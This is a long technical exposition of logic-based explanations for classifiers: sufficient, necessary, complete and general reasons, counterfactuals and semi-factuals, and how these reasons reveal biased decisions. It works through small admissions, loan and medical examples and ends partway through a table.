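The task is difficult partly because there can be so many reasons. Even for a decision tree, the number of reasons behind a single decision can be exponential in the number of features, so listing them all can take exponential time. It is still reasonable to hope for an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the combined size of the tree and the list.

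De Colnet and Marquis give evidence that a polynomial method for listing all sufficient reasons may be hard to find. Every bracket in a tree's complete reason is a set of characteristics, and a sufficient reason is a minimal set that includes at least one characteristic from each bracket. Finding all such sets is a classic problem in combinatorics, known as enumerating the minimal transversals of a hypergraph. Vladimir Gurvich and Leonid Khachiyan published a method in 1999 whose running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial. Whether a truly polynomial method exists was still an open question when de Colnet and Marquis wrote. They prove that a polynomial method for listing sufficient reasons, from either decision trees or OBDDs, would answer it.

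Listing all the prime implicants of the whole classifier is easier in this respect, even though there are at least as many of them as sufficient reasons. De Colnet and Marquis give an algorithm that takes a Decision-DNNF circuit and a number k, and returns k prime implicants in time polynomial in k and the size of the circuit. This works because a test has at least as many prime implicants as either of its branches, so the work done on the branches stays in proportion to the final list. But a test can have fewer sufficient reasons than one of its branches. In de Colnet and Marquis's toy classifier of creatures from Tolkien's Middle-earth, a test has only one sufficient reason while one of its branches has two. In a larger classifier, an algorithm could build huge lists for the branches and then discard nearly all of them.

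A single sufficient reason is easy to find in a tree or an OBDD by dropping characteristics one at a time, but it may be far from the shortest. Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that deciding whether a tree's decision has a sufficient reason of at most a given length is NP-complete. Darwiche and Ji therefore use a search that takes exponential time in the worst case. It looks for reasons of length 0, then at most 1, then at most 2, and stops at the first length that yields any. When several brackets must hold, it carries the characteristics already chosen into the next bracket and subtracts their number from the length still allowed. This keeps the search small when short reasons exist, which would explain why it timed out so rarely.

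A δ-sufficient reason gives a weaker guarantee. It is a set of the instance's characteristics for which at least a fraction δ of the instances that share them, rather than all, get the same decision. Such sets can be much smaller, but finding the smallest is still NP-hard for decision trees. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (Kozachinskiy, 2023) proves that even a rough approximation is NP-hard in general, because it is NP-hard to distinguish trees for which a very small set gives a very good guarantee from trees for which even a mediocre guarantee requires almost all the features.

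## What would have changed the decision, and what would not?

A counterfactual describes what would have happened if something had been different, such as what the classifier would have decided if Scott's grades had been poor. Anyone who can run the classifier can check one counterfactual by entering the changed application. But twenty yes-or-no features allow over a million applications, and a list of outcomes doesn't explain them. The complete reason yields all the minimal changes that reverse a decision, and it helps to explain why the decision stays the same after other changes.

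These counterfactuals describe only how the classifier would respond to different inputs. It takes a causal model to answer questions such as whether April's grades would have been different if she had never worked.

### Necessary characteristics

Darwiche and Hirth call a characteristic necessary for a decision if it appears in every sufficient reason. Scott's only necessary characteristic is his rich hometown, since all four of his reasons (EGR, ERW, E(not F)R and GRW) contain R. April has two, her exam pass and her first-time status, because both of her reasons (EFG and EFW) contain E and F. Robin has none, because no characteristic appears in all five of Robin's reasons.

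In a yes-or-no classifier, flipping one necessary characteristic and nothing else always reverses the decision. Suppose Scott did not come from a rich hometown but kept his other four characteristics and still got in. Those four would then guarantee admission whatever his hometown, so some minimal subset of them would be a sufficient reason. But every sufficient reason for his admission includes his rich hometown, so the classifier must reject him without it.

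Conversely, flipping a characteristic that is not necessary, and no other, leaves the decision unchanged, because at least one sufficient reason doesn't contain that characteristic and still guarantees the decision. The necessary characteristics are therefore exactly the ones that reverse the decision when flipped alone.

The condition "and nothing else" is essential. Take a classifier with two features and the formula

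X or not Y

An instance with both X and Y gets a yes, and its only sufficient reason is X, so X is necessary and Y is not. Flipping X alone gives a no, but flipping both gives a yes again, this time because of "not Y". Darwiche and Hirth's proposition says that the decision changes for an instance that disagrees with the original "on only one characteristic necessary for" the decision. Their proof assumes that this is the only difference between the two instances. The wording could also be read as allowing differences in other characteristics, but that reading is false, because the instance with neither X nor Y still gets a yes.

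The same thing happens with Scott. Without a rich hometown, he wouldn't get in. If he were also a first-time applicant, he would have exactly April's characteristics, and the classifier admits April.

Ordinary counterfactuals usually depend on the same condition without stating it. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, Aryal and Keane (2026) give the example of a bank that turns down a request for $70,000 and tells the customer it would have approved $68,000. They point out that this is informative only if everything else about the application stays the same.

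Flipping several necessary characteristics together may also preserve the decision. Darwiche and Hirth give this classifier:

(X and Y and Z) or (not X and not Y and Z)

One example classifier gives a yes when Z is true and X and Y have the same value. For an instance where all three are true, the only sufficient reason for the yes is XYZ, so all three characteristics are necessary and flipping any one gives a no. Flipping X and Y together keeps the yes, but the only sufficient reason becomes "not X, not Y, Z".

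They prove that this holds in general. If an instance loses at least one necessary characteristic and the decision stays the same, the old and new decisions share no sufficient reason. Every old reason contained the lost characteristic, so none is true of the changed instance. The old and new reasons can still overlap, as they do here in Z.

### "Because" and "even if ... because"

Darwiche and Hirth allow the statement "the decision was made because τ", where τ is a set of characteristics, only if τ is the sole sufficient reason for the decision. This rule doesn't allow the statement that Scott got in because he passed the exam, has good grades and comes from a rich hometown, since he has three other sufficient reasons. Five of the twelve successful applicants have only one sufficient reason, so the rule allows a "because" statement for each of them.

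One can quickly test whether such a statement exists by checking whether the necessary characteristics guarantee the decision by themselves. If there is only one sufficient reason, it consists of exactly the necessary characteristics, so they guarantee the decision. If there are several sufficient reasons, the necessary characteristics are only the part they share, which is not enough to guarantee the decision. April's necessary characteristics are E and F, but she also needs G or W, so there is no "because" statement about her admission.

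If April had no work experience, EFG would be the only prime implicant still true of her. She would still get in, because she passed the exam, is a first-time applicant and has good grades, but losing any one of these three characteristics would then lead to rejection.

A decision sticks "even if not ρ, because τ" if τ is the complete reason for the decision after every characteristic in ρ is flipped. Both ρ and τ must consist of characteristics that the original instance has. Since τ is a single set of characteristics, it is the only sufficient reason for the decision after the flip.

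Such statements also apply to rejections. Darwiche and Hirth use a simpler classifier that admits applicants who passed the exam and also have good grades, work experience or a previous application. Jackie has applied before and has work experience, but she has poor grades and failed the exam. The classifier would reject her even if she had good grades, because she failed the exam.

Robin shows the limits of these statements. Robin has all five characteristics in the positive form, and would get in without any one of them:

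| Robin's missing characteristic | Sufficient reasons for admission without it |
|---|---|
| Exam pass | GRW |
| First-time status | EGR, ERW, E(not F)R, GRW |
| Good grades | EFW, ERW |
| Work experience | EFG, EGR |
| Rich hometown | EFG, EFW |

Only the first row supports an "even if ... because" statement. Robin would get in even after failing the exam, because of good grades, work experience and a rich hometown. Robin would also get in without work experience, but there would be two sufficient reasons, and naming only one would leave out the other. The complete reason for the changed application, "E and G and (F or R)", still explains the decision fully, but it isn't a single set of characteristics.

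The requirement that τ come from the original instance rules out some other statements. Suppose Robin were a repeat applicant with poor grades and no work experience, but had still passed the exam and came from a rich hometown. The only sufficient reason for admission would then be E(not F)R, which includes being a repeat applicant. Robin is actually a first-time applicant, so this reason can't be the "because" part of a statement about Robin.

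Researchers in explainable AI call "even if" explanations semi-factuals. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, report that the term has no generally accepted definition. Some researchers look for the smallest sufficient reason, so that as many features as possible can vary freely. Others look for the most different instance that gets the same decision.

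For April, these two definitions give very different results. Each of her sufficient reasons has three characteristics, so the other two features can vary without changing the decision. The successful applicant least like her differs in four features and shares only the exam pass. That applicant is admitted because of E(not F)R, a condition April doesn't meet, so the comparison does little to explain her admission.

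In a user study by Aryal and Keane, people preferred semi-factuals that came with a reason to plain ones. Aryal and Keane give the example of a customer, Mark, who gets a $20,000 loan with a credit score of 550 and would have got one even if he had asked for $65,000. Their method finds the reason by increasing the amount step by step and measuring how much each feature contributes to approval. The contribution of the amount falls while that of the credit score rises, although the score itself never changes, so the method gives the credit score as the reason. The same pattern appeared in 89 percent of about 10,000 good semi-factuals that they collected from eight existing methods.

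This supports the general form of Darwiche and Hirth's statements, although the study didn't test the statements themselves. Darwiche and Hirth also use "because" in a stronger sense, for characteristics that guarantee the outcome, whereas Aryal and Keane use it for a feature with growing influence on the outcome.

### Necessary reasons

Robin has no necessary characteristic, so reversing Robin's decision takes at least two changes. Darwiche and Ji cover such cases with necessary reasons, which are the prime implicates of the complete reason. An implicate of a formula is a statement that joins characteristics with "or" and is true whenever the formula is true. It is prime if removing any characteristic would stop it from being an implicate.

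Scott's complete reason shows its prime implicates directly:

R and (E or G) and (E or W) and (not F or G or W)

The single R counts as a bracket with one member. In a complete reason no feature appears both plain and negated, so the brackets are exactly the prime implicates, provided that none of them contains another. Scott therefore has four necessary reasons. In each case, the classifier would reject him if he lost every characteristic in the set and kept all the others:

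| Necessary reason for Scott's admission | Sufficient reason for rejection after the change |
|---|---|
| {R} | not F, not R |
| {E, G} | not E, not G |
| {E, W} | not E, not W |
| {not F, G, W} | F, not G, not W |

The second row shows why this works. Every sufficient reason for Scott's admission contains E or G, so his other three characteristics don't guarantee admission, and the classifier must reject at least one applicant who has them. This applicant must lack both E and G, because if only one were missing, Scott's complete reason would still be true and the applicant would be admitted.

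Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues had already defined the same sets in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020), and called them "contrastive explanations". A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of characteristics such that the instance's other characteristics don't guarantee the decision. Darwiche and Ji prove that these sets are exactly the prime implicates of the complete reason.

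Contrastive explanations explain why a case got one outcome and not another. In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) study such questions more broadly by computing and comparing causes for both outcomes. Their framework covers a version of contrastive explanations that use as few characteristics as possible.

### The duality between necessary and sufficient reasons

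Ignatiev and colleagues prove that necessary and sufficient reasons determine each other. Each reason of one kind is a minimal set that includes at least one characteristic from every reason of the other kind. Mathematicians call such sets minimal hitting sets or minimal transversals.

Take {not F, G, W} and Scott's four sufficient reasons. G is in EGR, W is in ERW, "not F" is in E(not F)R, and both G and W are in GRW. None of the three can be left out:

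- Without "not F", the set would miss E(not F)R.
- Without G, it would miss EGR.
- Without W, it would miss ERW.

The proof uses Raymond Reiter's theorem from the 1980s about faults in devices. A list of all of Scott's characteristics contradicts the assumption that the classifier rejects him. A minimal set of characteristics that contradicts this assumption is a sufficient reason, because it guarantees admission. A minimal set whose removal eliminates the contradiction is a necessary reason, because rejection is then possible. Such a set must include at least one characteristic from every sufficient reason.

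The duality is also useful for checking hand-worked examples, including one in the same paper. The classifier in that example predicts that a user will skip anything long and read anything short, except a follow-up by an unknown author. For a short item that starts a new thread and has a known author, Ignatiev and colleagues give "short and new thread" as the only sufficient reason for predicting that the user will read it. They miss a second sufficient reason, "short and known author". If theirs were the only one, the duality would imply that making the item a follow-up is enough to change the prediction to "skip", but the prediction stays "read" because the author is known.

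Another consequence of the duality, given in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), is that a feature is in some sufficient reason for a decision exactly when it is in some necessary reason for that decision. A feature that is in neither kind of reason, such as April's hometown, has no part in the complete reason, and changing it alone can't affect the decision.

The lists of sufficient and necessary reasons can differ greatly in length. For the license applicant with all forty documents, the decision has over a million sufficient reasons but only twenty necessary ones, each consisting of the two documents in one category.

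### Nearest counterfactuals

The most common kind of counterfactual explanation presents the smallest change that would have led to a different outcome. Artelt and colleagues give the standard definition, in which the change must produce the desired output and its size can be measured by how many features change, how far they move or how much effort the change takes.

If the features are yes-or-no and distance is the number of features that change, the nearest counterfactuals correspond exactly to the shortest necessary reasons, as Darwiche and Ji point out. Scott's nearest counterfactual changes only his hometown. April has two, one without the exam pass and one without first-time status. Robin has five, each changing the two features in one of the necessary reasons {E, G}, {E, W}, {E, R}, {F, R} and {G, W}.

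The full list of necessary reasons is also useful when some features are harder to change than others. Suppose each feature has a positive weight for how hard it is to change, and the difficulty of a change is the sum of the weights of the features it flips. The easiest change then never includes an unnecessary flip, so it always corresponds to a necessary reason. If we treat Scott's hometown as impossible to change and give every other feature the same weight, {R} drops out and the easiest changes are {E, G} and {E, W}.

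This matters most to people who want to turn a rejection into an approval. Suppose April applied a second time with her exam pass, good grades and work experience. The classifier would reject her because she had applied before and doesn't come from a rich hometown. The necessary reasons for this rejection are {not F} and {not R}. She can't change either, and improving anything else wouldn't help.

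Darwiche and Ji give an algorithm that finds all the shortest necessary reasons, provided the two sides of an "or" in the complete reason never share a feature. It first calculates their length. A single characteristic has length 1, an "or" has the total length of its parts, and an "and" has the length of its shortest part. For Scott, the brackets have lengths 1, 2, 2 and 3, so the shortest necessary reason has length 1. The algorithm then ignores every part of an "and" that is longer than the shortest, and lists the reasons that remain. Its running time is at most proportional to the size of the formula multiplied by the number of reasons found.

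For other kinds of classifier, finding a nearest counterfactual is usually hard. Artelt and colleagues review the known results and find that the main exceptions are decision trees, decision diagrams and monotonic classifiers. They also prove that even an approximately nearest counterfactual is hard to find in several settings. Most methods in use are heuristics, which find a change that works but don't guarantee that it is the smallest.

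### What one complete reason leaves open

If a changed application still satisfies Scott's complete reason, the applicant certainly gets in. If it violates the complete reason, then by Darwiche and Ji's result on congruence, either the decision is different or it is the same for a different reason.

The admissions classifier is small enough to count the cases. There are 31 ways to change Scott's application:

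- Eight of them still satisfy his complete reason, so the applicant gets in.
- Four flip exactly the characteristics in one of his necessary reasons, so the classifier rejects the applicant.
- The other 19 violate his complete reason and also include changes beyond a single necessary reason. The classifier rejects 16 of these applicants and admits three, who are April and the two applicants who resemble her.

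Scott's complete reason can't separate those three from the 16, because it covers only how his own characteristics guarantee admission. April gets in partly because she is a first-time applicant, and F does not appear in Scott's complete reason. In such a case, one has to run the classifier on the changed application to learn the decision, and compute a new complete reason to explain it. Darwiche and Hirth compute a new complete reason whenever they check an "even if ... because" statement.

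Even when the outcome is certain, a new computation is sometimes necessary to find all the reasons for it. If Scott were a first-time applicant, he would have the same characteristics as Robin and would still satisfy his old complete reason, so he would be admitted. But he would also gain two sufficient reasons, EFG and EFW, which can't be found from his old complete reason.

When a feature has more than two values, flipping it is no longer well defined, and even changing every characteristic in a necessary reason may not change the decision.

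### Five types of counterfactual explanation

In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) compare notions of counterfactual by their formal properties. They treat an explainer as a function that takes a classifier and an instance and returns a set of explanations, and they list nine properties, or axioms, that an explainer might have. For example, "Success" means that the explainer always returns at least one explanation, and "Equivalence" means that instances with the same decision get the same explanations.

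They distinguish two basic forms of reason. A necessary reason is a set of characteristics whose absence would change the decision, and a sufficient reason is a set of values whose presence would change it. This use of "sufficient" is nearly the reverse of Darwiche and Hirth's, in which a sufficient reason guarantees the actual decision. The two forms divide into five types. "Global" explanations concern everyone who gets a given decision, while "local" ones concern a single instance.

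| Type | What it consists of | Example for Scott's admission |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Characteristics that everyone with this decision has | None |
| Local necessary | Characteristics of the instance; any change to all of them, and to nothing else, changes the decision | {R} |
| Global sufficient | Values that rule out this decision for everyone | not F, not R |
| Local sufficient, sceptical | Values that rule it out for everyone, none of which the instance has | not E, not G |
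| Local sufficient, credulous | New values that change the decision if everything else stays the same | not R |

The last two rows differ in how much they guarantee. "Not R" would lead to Scott's rejection, but April is admitted with it. "Not E, not G" rules out admission for everyone.

Amgoud and Cooper prove that seven combinations of axioms are impossible. One combines Success and Equivalence with the requirements that no explanation is empty and that every explanation consists of the instance's own characteristics. These four can't all hold for the admissions classifier, because all twelve successful applicants would need the same explanation, but they have no characteristic in common.

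Three other requirements cannot all be met: every instance has an explanation, the explanation contains only new values, and those values rule out the instance's decision for any instance that has them. The classifier "X or not Y" is a counterexample. An instance with X and Y gets a yes, and its new values are "not X" and "not Y", but an instance with both of those also gets a yes.

A third combination requires every instance to have an explanation that consists of its own characteristics and guarantees a different decision however those characteristics change. This is impossible in general because features can have more than two values. Amgoud and Cooper give the example of a classifier that uses the temperature and a friend's favorite activity to choose between the beach, the mountains and the cinema. If it is freezing and the friend likes reading, the classifier chooses the cinema. Changing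 the temperature to hot leads to the beach, but changing it to mild still leads to the cinema. Changing the activity, or both features together, doesn't guarantee a different choice either. If every feature has only two values, each characteristic can change in only one way, and the requirements can be met unless the classifier makes the same decision for every instance.

They also prove which axioms characterize each type. For example, an explainer returns only credulous sufficient reasons exactly when each of its explanations is a set of new values that changes the decision if everything else stays the same. Nearly all existing counterfactual explainers are of this type, including those that look for the nearest counterfactual. These explainers differ only in how they rank the possible changes.

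If all features are yes-or-no, the necessary reasons of Ignatiev and colleagues and of Darwiche and Ji are local necessary reasons in this scheme. If features can take more than two values, these reasons guarantee only that some change to the characteristics would reverse the decision. Amgoud and Cooper consider them useless to people in that case because they don't identify the change. This seems too harsh, since knowing which features to change is still informative, but the explanation is incomplete.

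They also reject the "necessary reason" of Darwiche and Hirth's 2020 paper as a counterfactual explanation. They describe it as the set of characteristics common to all sufficient reasons, and object that changing the whole set may not change the decision. The 2020 paper used the term only when this set is also the sole sufficient reason, and the 2022 version dropped the term. The objection still applies to this narrower notion. For example, if a classifier gives a yes when X and Y have the same value, XY is the sole sufficient reason for an instance that has both, but flipping both leaves the decision unchanged. The objection doesn't apply to the individual characteristics in the set, because in a yes-or-no classifier flipping any one of them alone reverses the decision. Each is therefore a local necessary reason of length 1.

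Amgoud and Cooper suggest that necessary reasons suit people better than sufficient ones because they are more compact. "If it had not been hot" covers both mild and freezing weather, while sufficient reasons must list the two separately. They base this on earlier research into people's preference for short explanations, not on a test of the five types. Necessary reasons are more compact only when features have more than two values. For a yes-or-no feature, "without a rich hometown" is the only alternative to "with a rich hometown", so the two forms are equally long.

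If the classifier is an arbitrary formula with yes-or-no features, finding one explanation is NP-hard for four of the five types. The exception is the sceptical sufficient reason, which only requires running the classifier on the instance with every feature flipped. If the decision changes, the full set of flipped values is an explanation of this type. If the decision stays the same, no such explanation exists, because any set of new values is also true of the flipped instance and so can't rule the decision out.

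## What changes when a feature has more than two values?

A feature with three or more values can change in several ways, and different changes can lead to different decisions. Darwiche and Ji show this with another admissions classifier. Its features are an SAT score (below 1450 or not), grades (low, medium or high), an essay and an interview (each passed or failed).

The classifier rejects an applicant with a score below 1450, medium grades, a failed essay and a failed interview. The complete reason is

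interview failed and [essay failed or (score below 1450 and grades medium)]

It yields three necessary reasons:

- the failed interview
- the failed essay and the low score
- the failed essay and the medium grades

Each of the first two sets can change in only one way, and that change gets the applicant in. The third can change in two ways, both with a passed essay. If the grades become high, the applicant gets in. If they become low, the classifier still rejects the applicant, but for a different reason. The two rejected applications share only the low score and the failed interview, which don't guarantee rejection because high grades and a passed essay would outweigh them.

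A necessary reason thus shows the applicant which features to change but not which new values to aim for. The complete reason doesn't include those values because it contains only the applicant's own, so low and high grades both count as "not medium". The applicant can easily guess that high grades are better than low ones, but categories such as blood types have no natural order on which to base a guess.

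### Reaching a particular class

A similar problem arises when a classifier has more than two classes. Darwiche gives the example of a lender that can approve a large loan, approve a small loan or decline the application. A customer approved for a small loan may want to know how to get a large one. The necessary reasons for the small loan don't show which changes lead to a large loan and which lead to a refusal.

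A targeted contrastive explanation is a minimal set of characteristics that can be changed to reach one chosen class. Darwiche and Ji obtain such explanations by merging all the other classes into one. If the chosen class is a large loan, the decision to explain becomes "anything except a large loan", which can only be reversed by getting a large loan. In a decision tree, merging the classes only requires relabeling the endpoints before constructing the complete reason.

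In one example, a decision tree has two yes-or-no features, X and Y, and three classes. Changing X moves one instance in class 2 to class 1, and changing Y moves it to class 3. The complete reason for class 2 therefore has two necessary reasons, one for each feature. The complete reason for "not class 3" has only one, the instance's value of Y. If class 1 were a refusal, class 2 a small loan and class 3 a large one, a customer who wanted the large loan but relied on the untargeted explanation (the reason for class 2) might change X and be refused.

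In a random forest, the trees' votes can tie, so an instance may belong to two classes. The original method assumes each instance has a single class, and Ji and Darwiche extend it to cover ties.

### The general reason

Targeting fixes the class but doesn't supply the new feature values. In *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, Ji and Darwiche (2023) supply them by relaxing the requirement that a complete reason use only the instance's own characteristics. Their general reason may also use any weaker statement about a single feature that follows from the instance. If the instance has medium grades, for example, the general reason may use "grades are low or medium" but not "grades are low", which doesn't follow.

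To compute the general reason, one takes the formula φ for the decision and replaces it, for each characteristic x of the instance in turn, by

φ and φ|x

where φ|x is φ with the feature set to the value in x. The result is true of every case that gets the decision and would keep it if any of its features, singly or together, took the instance's values. The complete reason is stricter, since the decision must survive every possible change to the features in which the case differs from the instance. If a feature has only two values, the only possible change is to the instance's value, so the two kinds of reason are the same for yes-or-no classifiers.

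Darwiche illustrates the difference with a decision tree that tests age and body-mass index (BMI). Its thresholds divide ages into three bands and BMI into four, and it gives these answers:

| Age | BMI under 25 | BMI 25 to under 27 | BMI 27 to under 30 | BMI 30 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | no | no | no | yes |
| 18 to under 40 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 40 or over | no | yes | yes | yes |

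A person aged 42 with a BMI of 28 gets a yes. Neither feature is enough by itself, since someone under 18 with the same BMI gets a no, and so does someone of 42 with a BMI under 25. The complete reason is therefore "age 40 or over, and BMI from 27 to under 30", which merely repeats the instance. The general reason is more useful:

(age 18 or over and BMI 27 or over) or (age 40 or over and BMI 25 or over)

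The general reason covers five of the six combinations that get a yes, whereas the complete reason covers one. The general reason leaves out the sixth, an age under 18 with a BMI of 30 or over, because changing the BMI to 28, the instance's value, would change the answer to no.

The values in a general reason don't have to form a single range. For the flower that the iris tree classifies as *Iris virginica*, the general reason is that the length is above 4.9 and the width is either between 0.6 and 1.5 or above 1.7. The reason excludes widths between 1.5 and 1.7 because the tree assigns them to another species.

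For decision trees and graphs, one change to the closed form for the complete reason gives the general reason, which can also be computed in linear time. For each branch that the instance doesn't follow, the bracket contains every value that avoids the branch, not just the instance's own value.

### General sufficient and general necessary reasons

The prime implicants of the general reason are its weakest guarantees of the decision, but some use more features than needed. A general sufficient reason is a prime implicant for which no other prime implicant uses a proper subset of its features. General necessary reasons are the prime implicates that meet the same condition.

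The 42-year-old has two general sufficient reasons, which are the two brackets of the general reason, and two general necessary reasons, "age 18 or over" and "BMI 25 or over". The second necessary reason is much more informative than the ordinary one, "BMI from 27 to under 30". A BMI of 32 violates the ordinary reason without changing the answer, but if the age stays the same, any BMI under 25 violates the general reason and changes the answer to no.

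Ji and Darwiche prove that every change that violates a general necessary reason and leaves all other features alone reverses the decision. For the rejected college applicant, the ordinary necessary reason made up of the failed essay and the medium grades becomes the general necessary reason "the essay failed, or grades are low or medium". The only way to violate this is to pass the essay and have high grades.

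Darwiche's example of a patient named Lara shows how much an ordinary necessary reason can leave open. Lara has diabetes, is overweight and has blood type A, and a classifier predicts that she has a certain disease. One necessary reason consists of her weight and blood type. There are six ways to change both:

| New weight | Type B | Type AB | Type O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | yes | no | no |
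| Underweight | yes | yes | no |

Only three of the six reverse the decision. Two general necessary reasons identify all three:

- "Overweight, or type A, B or AB" rules out the two changes to type O.
- "Underweight or overweight, or type A or B" rules out normal weight with type AB or O.

The condition on features also removes a redundant explanation of Lara's result. Her general reason has a prime implicant that combines diabetes, a weight that isn't normal and a blood type other than O. This combination guarantees the decision, but diabetes and being overweight already guarantee it without the blood type. After such cases are removed, replacing each set of values with the instance's own value turns the general sufficient reasons into exactly the ordinary ones. The same is true of necessary reasons.

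But this condition means that general sufficient reasons, unlike ordinary ones, can lose some of the information in the formula they come from. In an example from Ji and Darwiche, the answer is yes if X and Y are both 1, or if Z is 1 and X and Y are each 1 or 2. For an instance where all three are 1, the general necessary reasons are "X is 1 or 2" and "Y is 1 or 2". Changing X to 2 and Z to 2 together gives a no, although neither change does so alone. The general necessary reasons omit this pair of changes because changing X to 3 is enough by itself. Someone who could change a feature to 2 but not to 3 would have to consult the full general reason to find this option.

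General necessary reasons also extend the account of nearest counterfactuals to features with more than two values. In their 2026 work on random forests, Ji and Darwiche use the shortest of these reasons to list every way to reverse a decision with the fewest changes.

### Widening a single reason

*Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) starts from one sufficient reason and widens it by adding other values of its features. It tries these values one at a time and keeps each one if the decision is still guaranteed. The result is an "inflated" explanation.

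The result can depend on which feature is widened first. For the 42-year-old, widening age first gives "age 18 or over and BMI 27 or over", while widening BMI first gives "age 40 or over and BMI 25 or over". The general reason contains both.

Inflation has the advantage of needing only a solver that can check whether the decision is guaranteed, with no compiled formula. Izza and colleagues tested it on random forests of 100 trees trained on 38 data sets. Computing an inflated explanation took 7.11 seconds on average on a laptop, and the slowest data set averaged 144.48 seconds. Inflation added values for all but three data sets.

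For numeric features without fixed bands, their simplest method moves the ends of each range in small steps. For example, a course grade is based on the higher of two marks, a project mark and a weighted average of quiz, exam and homework. A student with 5 on the quiz and 8 on the project gets a B. With steps of 0.2, the method finds that a quiz mark from 0 to 6.6 and a project mark from 7 to 8.8 guarantee the B. The true upper limits are just under 6.67 and 9, and larger steps could miss them by more. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) avoids this problem by using optimization to find the ends.

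### A protected feature with several values

A decision is biased if changing only the protected features could change it. If the only protected feature has two values, there is one alternative to check. If it has more, as an age band might, there are several alternatives, and the decision is biased if any one of them would change it.

Izza and colleagues describe a classifier that predicts accident risk from a driver's age group and car color. It predicts no risk for adults. For juniors and seniors, it predicts a risk if the car is red, blue, green or black, and no risk if the car is silver or white. If age group is a protected feature, the decision for a junior with a red car is biased, because an adult with the same car would get a different prediction. An auditor who compared the junior only with a senior who has a red car would miss this bias, because the classifier predicts a risk for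 both.

The complete reason, "junior and red", is enough to detect this bias, because the only sufficient reason includes age. But it could suggest that the classifier treats young drivers worse than everyone else. The general reason, "junior or senior, and red, blue, green or black", shows that the classifier treats seniors just as badly and favors adults.

With one protected feature, the general reason identifies every value that would change the decision. One inserts the instance's unprotected values, and what remains is true for exactly those values of the protected feature that keep the decision. If age were protected in Darwiche's tree, the result for a 42-year-old would depend on BMI:

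| BMI | Ages that would change the yes to a no |
|---|---|
| 26 | under 40 |
| 28 | under 18 |
| 32 | none |

The first two decisions are biased, and the third is not. In each biased case, one general necessary reason mentions only age and lists the ages at which the decision stays the same. For a BMI of 28, that reason is "age 18 or over".

This method can fail to separate the values correctly when there are several protected features, because changes to two of them may cancel out. If a classifier returns yes when X and Y are equal, changing both preserves the decision, but the general reason for an instance where both are true is XY. An auditor has to run the classifier on every combination to find all the ones that change the decision. Three age groups, two sexes and five ethnicities make 30 combinations, so there are 29 alternatives to check for each person.

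The age bands must also be split at every age threshold the classifier uses. Suppose an auditor used only two bands, under 40 and 40 or over, and chose a 30-year-old to represent the younger band. At a BMI of 28, the 30-year-old and the 42-year-old both get a yes, so the auditor would miss that people under 18 get a no. A small tree has few thresholds, but Darwiche reports random forests in which dividing features this way produces thousands of values.

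## How do the reasons show that a decision or a classifier is biased?

Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only the instance's protected features could change the decision. They call a classifier biased if it makes at least one biased decision. Both definitions depend only on how the classifier responds to its inputs, not on who applies, how often each group is admitted, or what the designers intended.

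A biased decision can favor or harm the applicant. The classifier admits Scott but rejects an applicant who differs from him only in not coming from a rich hometown. Both decisions are biased, the first in Scott's favor and the second against the other applicant.

Every biased decision has a counterpart of this kind, because undoing the change of protected features reverses the decision again. If there is only one protected feature and it has two values, the counterparts form pairs, so a classifier makes as many biased admissions as biased rejections. With several protected features the numbers can differ. Darwiche and Marquis describe a classifier that grants a loan if three conditions hold:

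- The applicant owns a home or has a high income.
- The applicant has never defaulted on a loan or has a guarantor.
- The applicant has never defaulted on a loan or has a high income.

Of the 16 possible applicants, eight get the loan. If home ownership and past defaults were protected features, all eight refusals would be biased, because anyone who owns a home and has never defaulted gets the loan. Only four of the eight approvals would be biased, because the other four go to applicants with a guarantor and a high income, who get the loan whatever their protected features are.

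These definitions also apply beyond yes-or-no decisions. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) formalizes explanations and bias in a logic that allows more than two outputs, classifiers that cover only some instances, and infinitely many features.

### Biased decisions

Darwiche and Hirth prove that a decision is biased exactly when each of its sufficient reasons contains at least one protected feature.

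A decision is unbiased if one of its sufficient reasons contains no protected feature. Anyone who differs from the applicant only in protected features still has all the characteristics in that reason, and so gets the same decision.

Suppose every sufficient reason for a decision contains a protected feature. The applicant's unprotected characteristics then can't guarantee the decision by themselves, because otherwise some minimal subset of them would be a sufficient reason with no protected feature. So at least one other applicant has the same unprotected characteristics but gets a different decision. The decision is biased because the two applicants differ only in protected features.

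The sufficient reasons don't all have to contain the same protected feature. Darwiche and Hirth show this with another admissions classifier, in which M stands for being male:

G and (E or M or R)

Applicants are admitted if they have good grades (G) and meet at least one of three other conditions: they passed the exam, are male (M) or come from a rich hometown (R). Sex and hometown are protected features. Bob is a man from a rich hometown who has good grades but failed the exam. His admission has two sufficient reasons, GM and GR. Each contains a protected feature, so the decision is biased, even though good grades are the only feature the two reasons share.

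Bob would still be admitted if he were a woman, because he has good grades and comes from a rich hometown (GR). He would also be admitted if he didn't come from a rich hometown, because he has good grades and is a man (GM). The classifier rejects Nancy, a woman who has good grades, failed the exam and doesn't come from a rich hometown. Darwiche and Hirth introduce her as someone similar to Bob but without the rich hometown. For the example to work, she must also differ from him in sex, which they include in their list of her characteristics.

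An auditor who changed Bob's protected features one at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that the decision is unbiased. Changing one feature alone can reverse a decision only if that feature is in every sufficient reason. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025) proves this for features with any number of values. Changing R alone reverses the decision on Scott, because all four of his reasons contain R, but changing any one of Bob's protected features does not reverse the decision on him.

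### The same test with necessary reasons

Equivalently, a decision is biased exactly when at least one of its necessary reasons consists entirely of protected features. This follows from the duality between necessary and sufficient reasons: each necessary reason is a minimal set that includes at least one characteristic from every sufficient reason.

If every sufficient reason contains a protected feature, then the set of the applicant's protected features includes at least one feature from each sufficient reason. Dropping the features that aren't needed for this leaves a necessary reason that contains only protected features. Conversely, if a necessary reason contains only protected features, every sufficient reason contains at least one of them.

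| Applicant | Necessary reasons for admission | Those with protected features only |
|---|---|---|
| Scott | {R}, {E, G}, {E, W}, {not F, G, W} | {R} |
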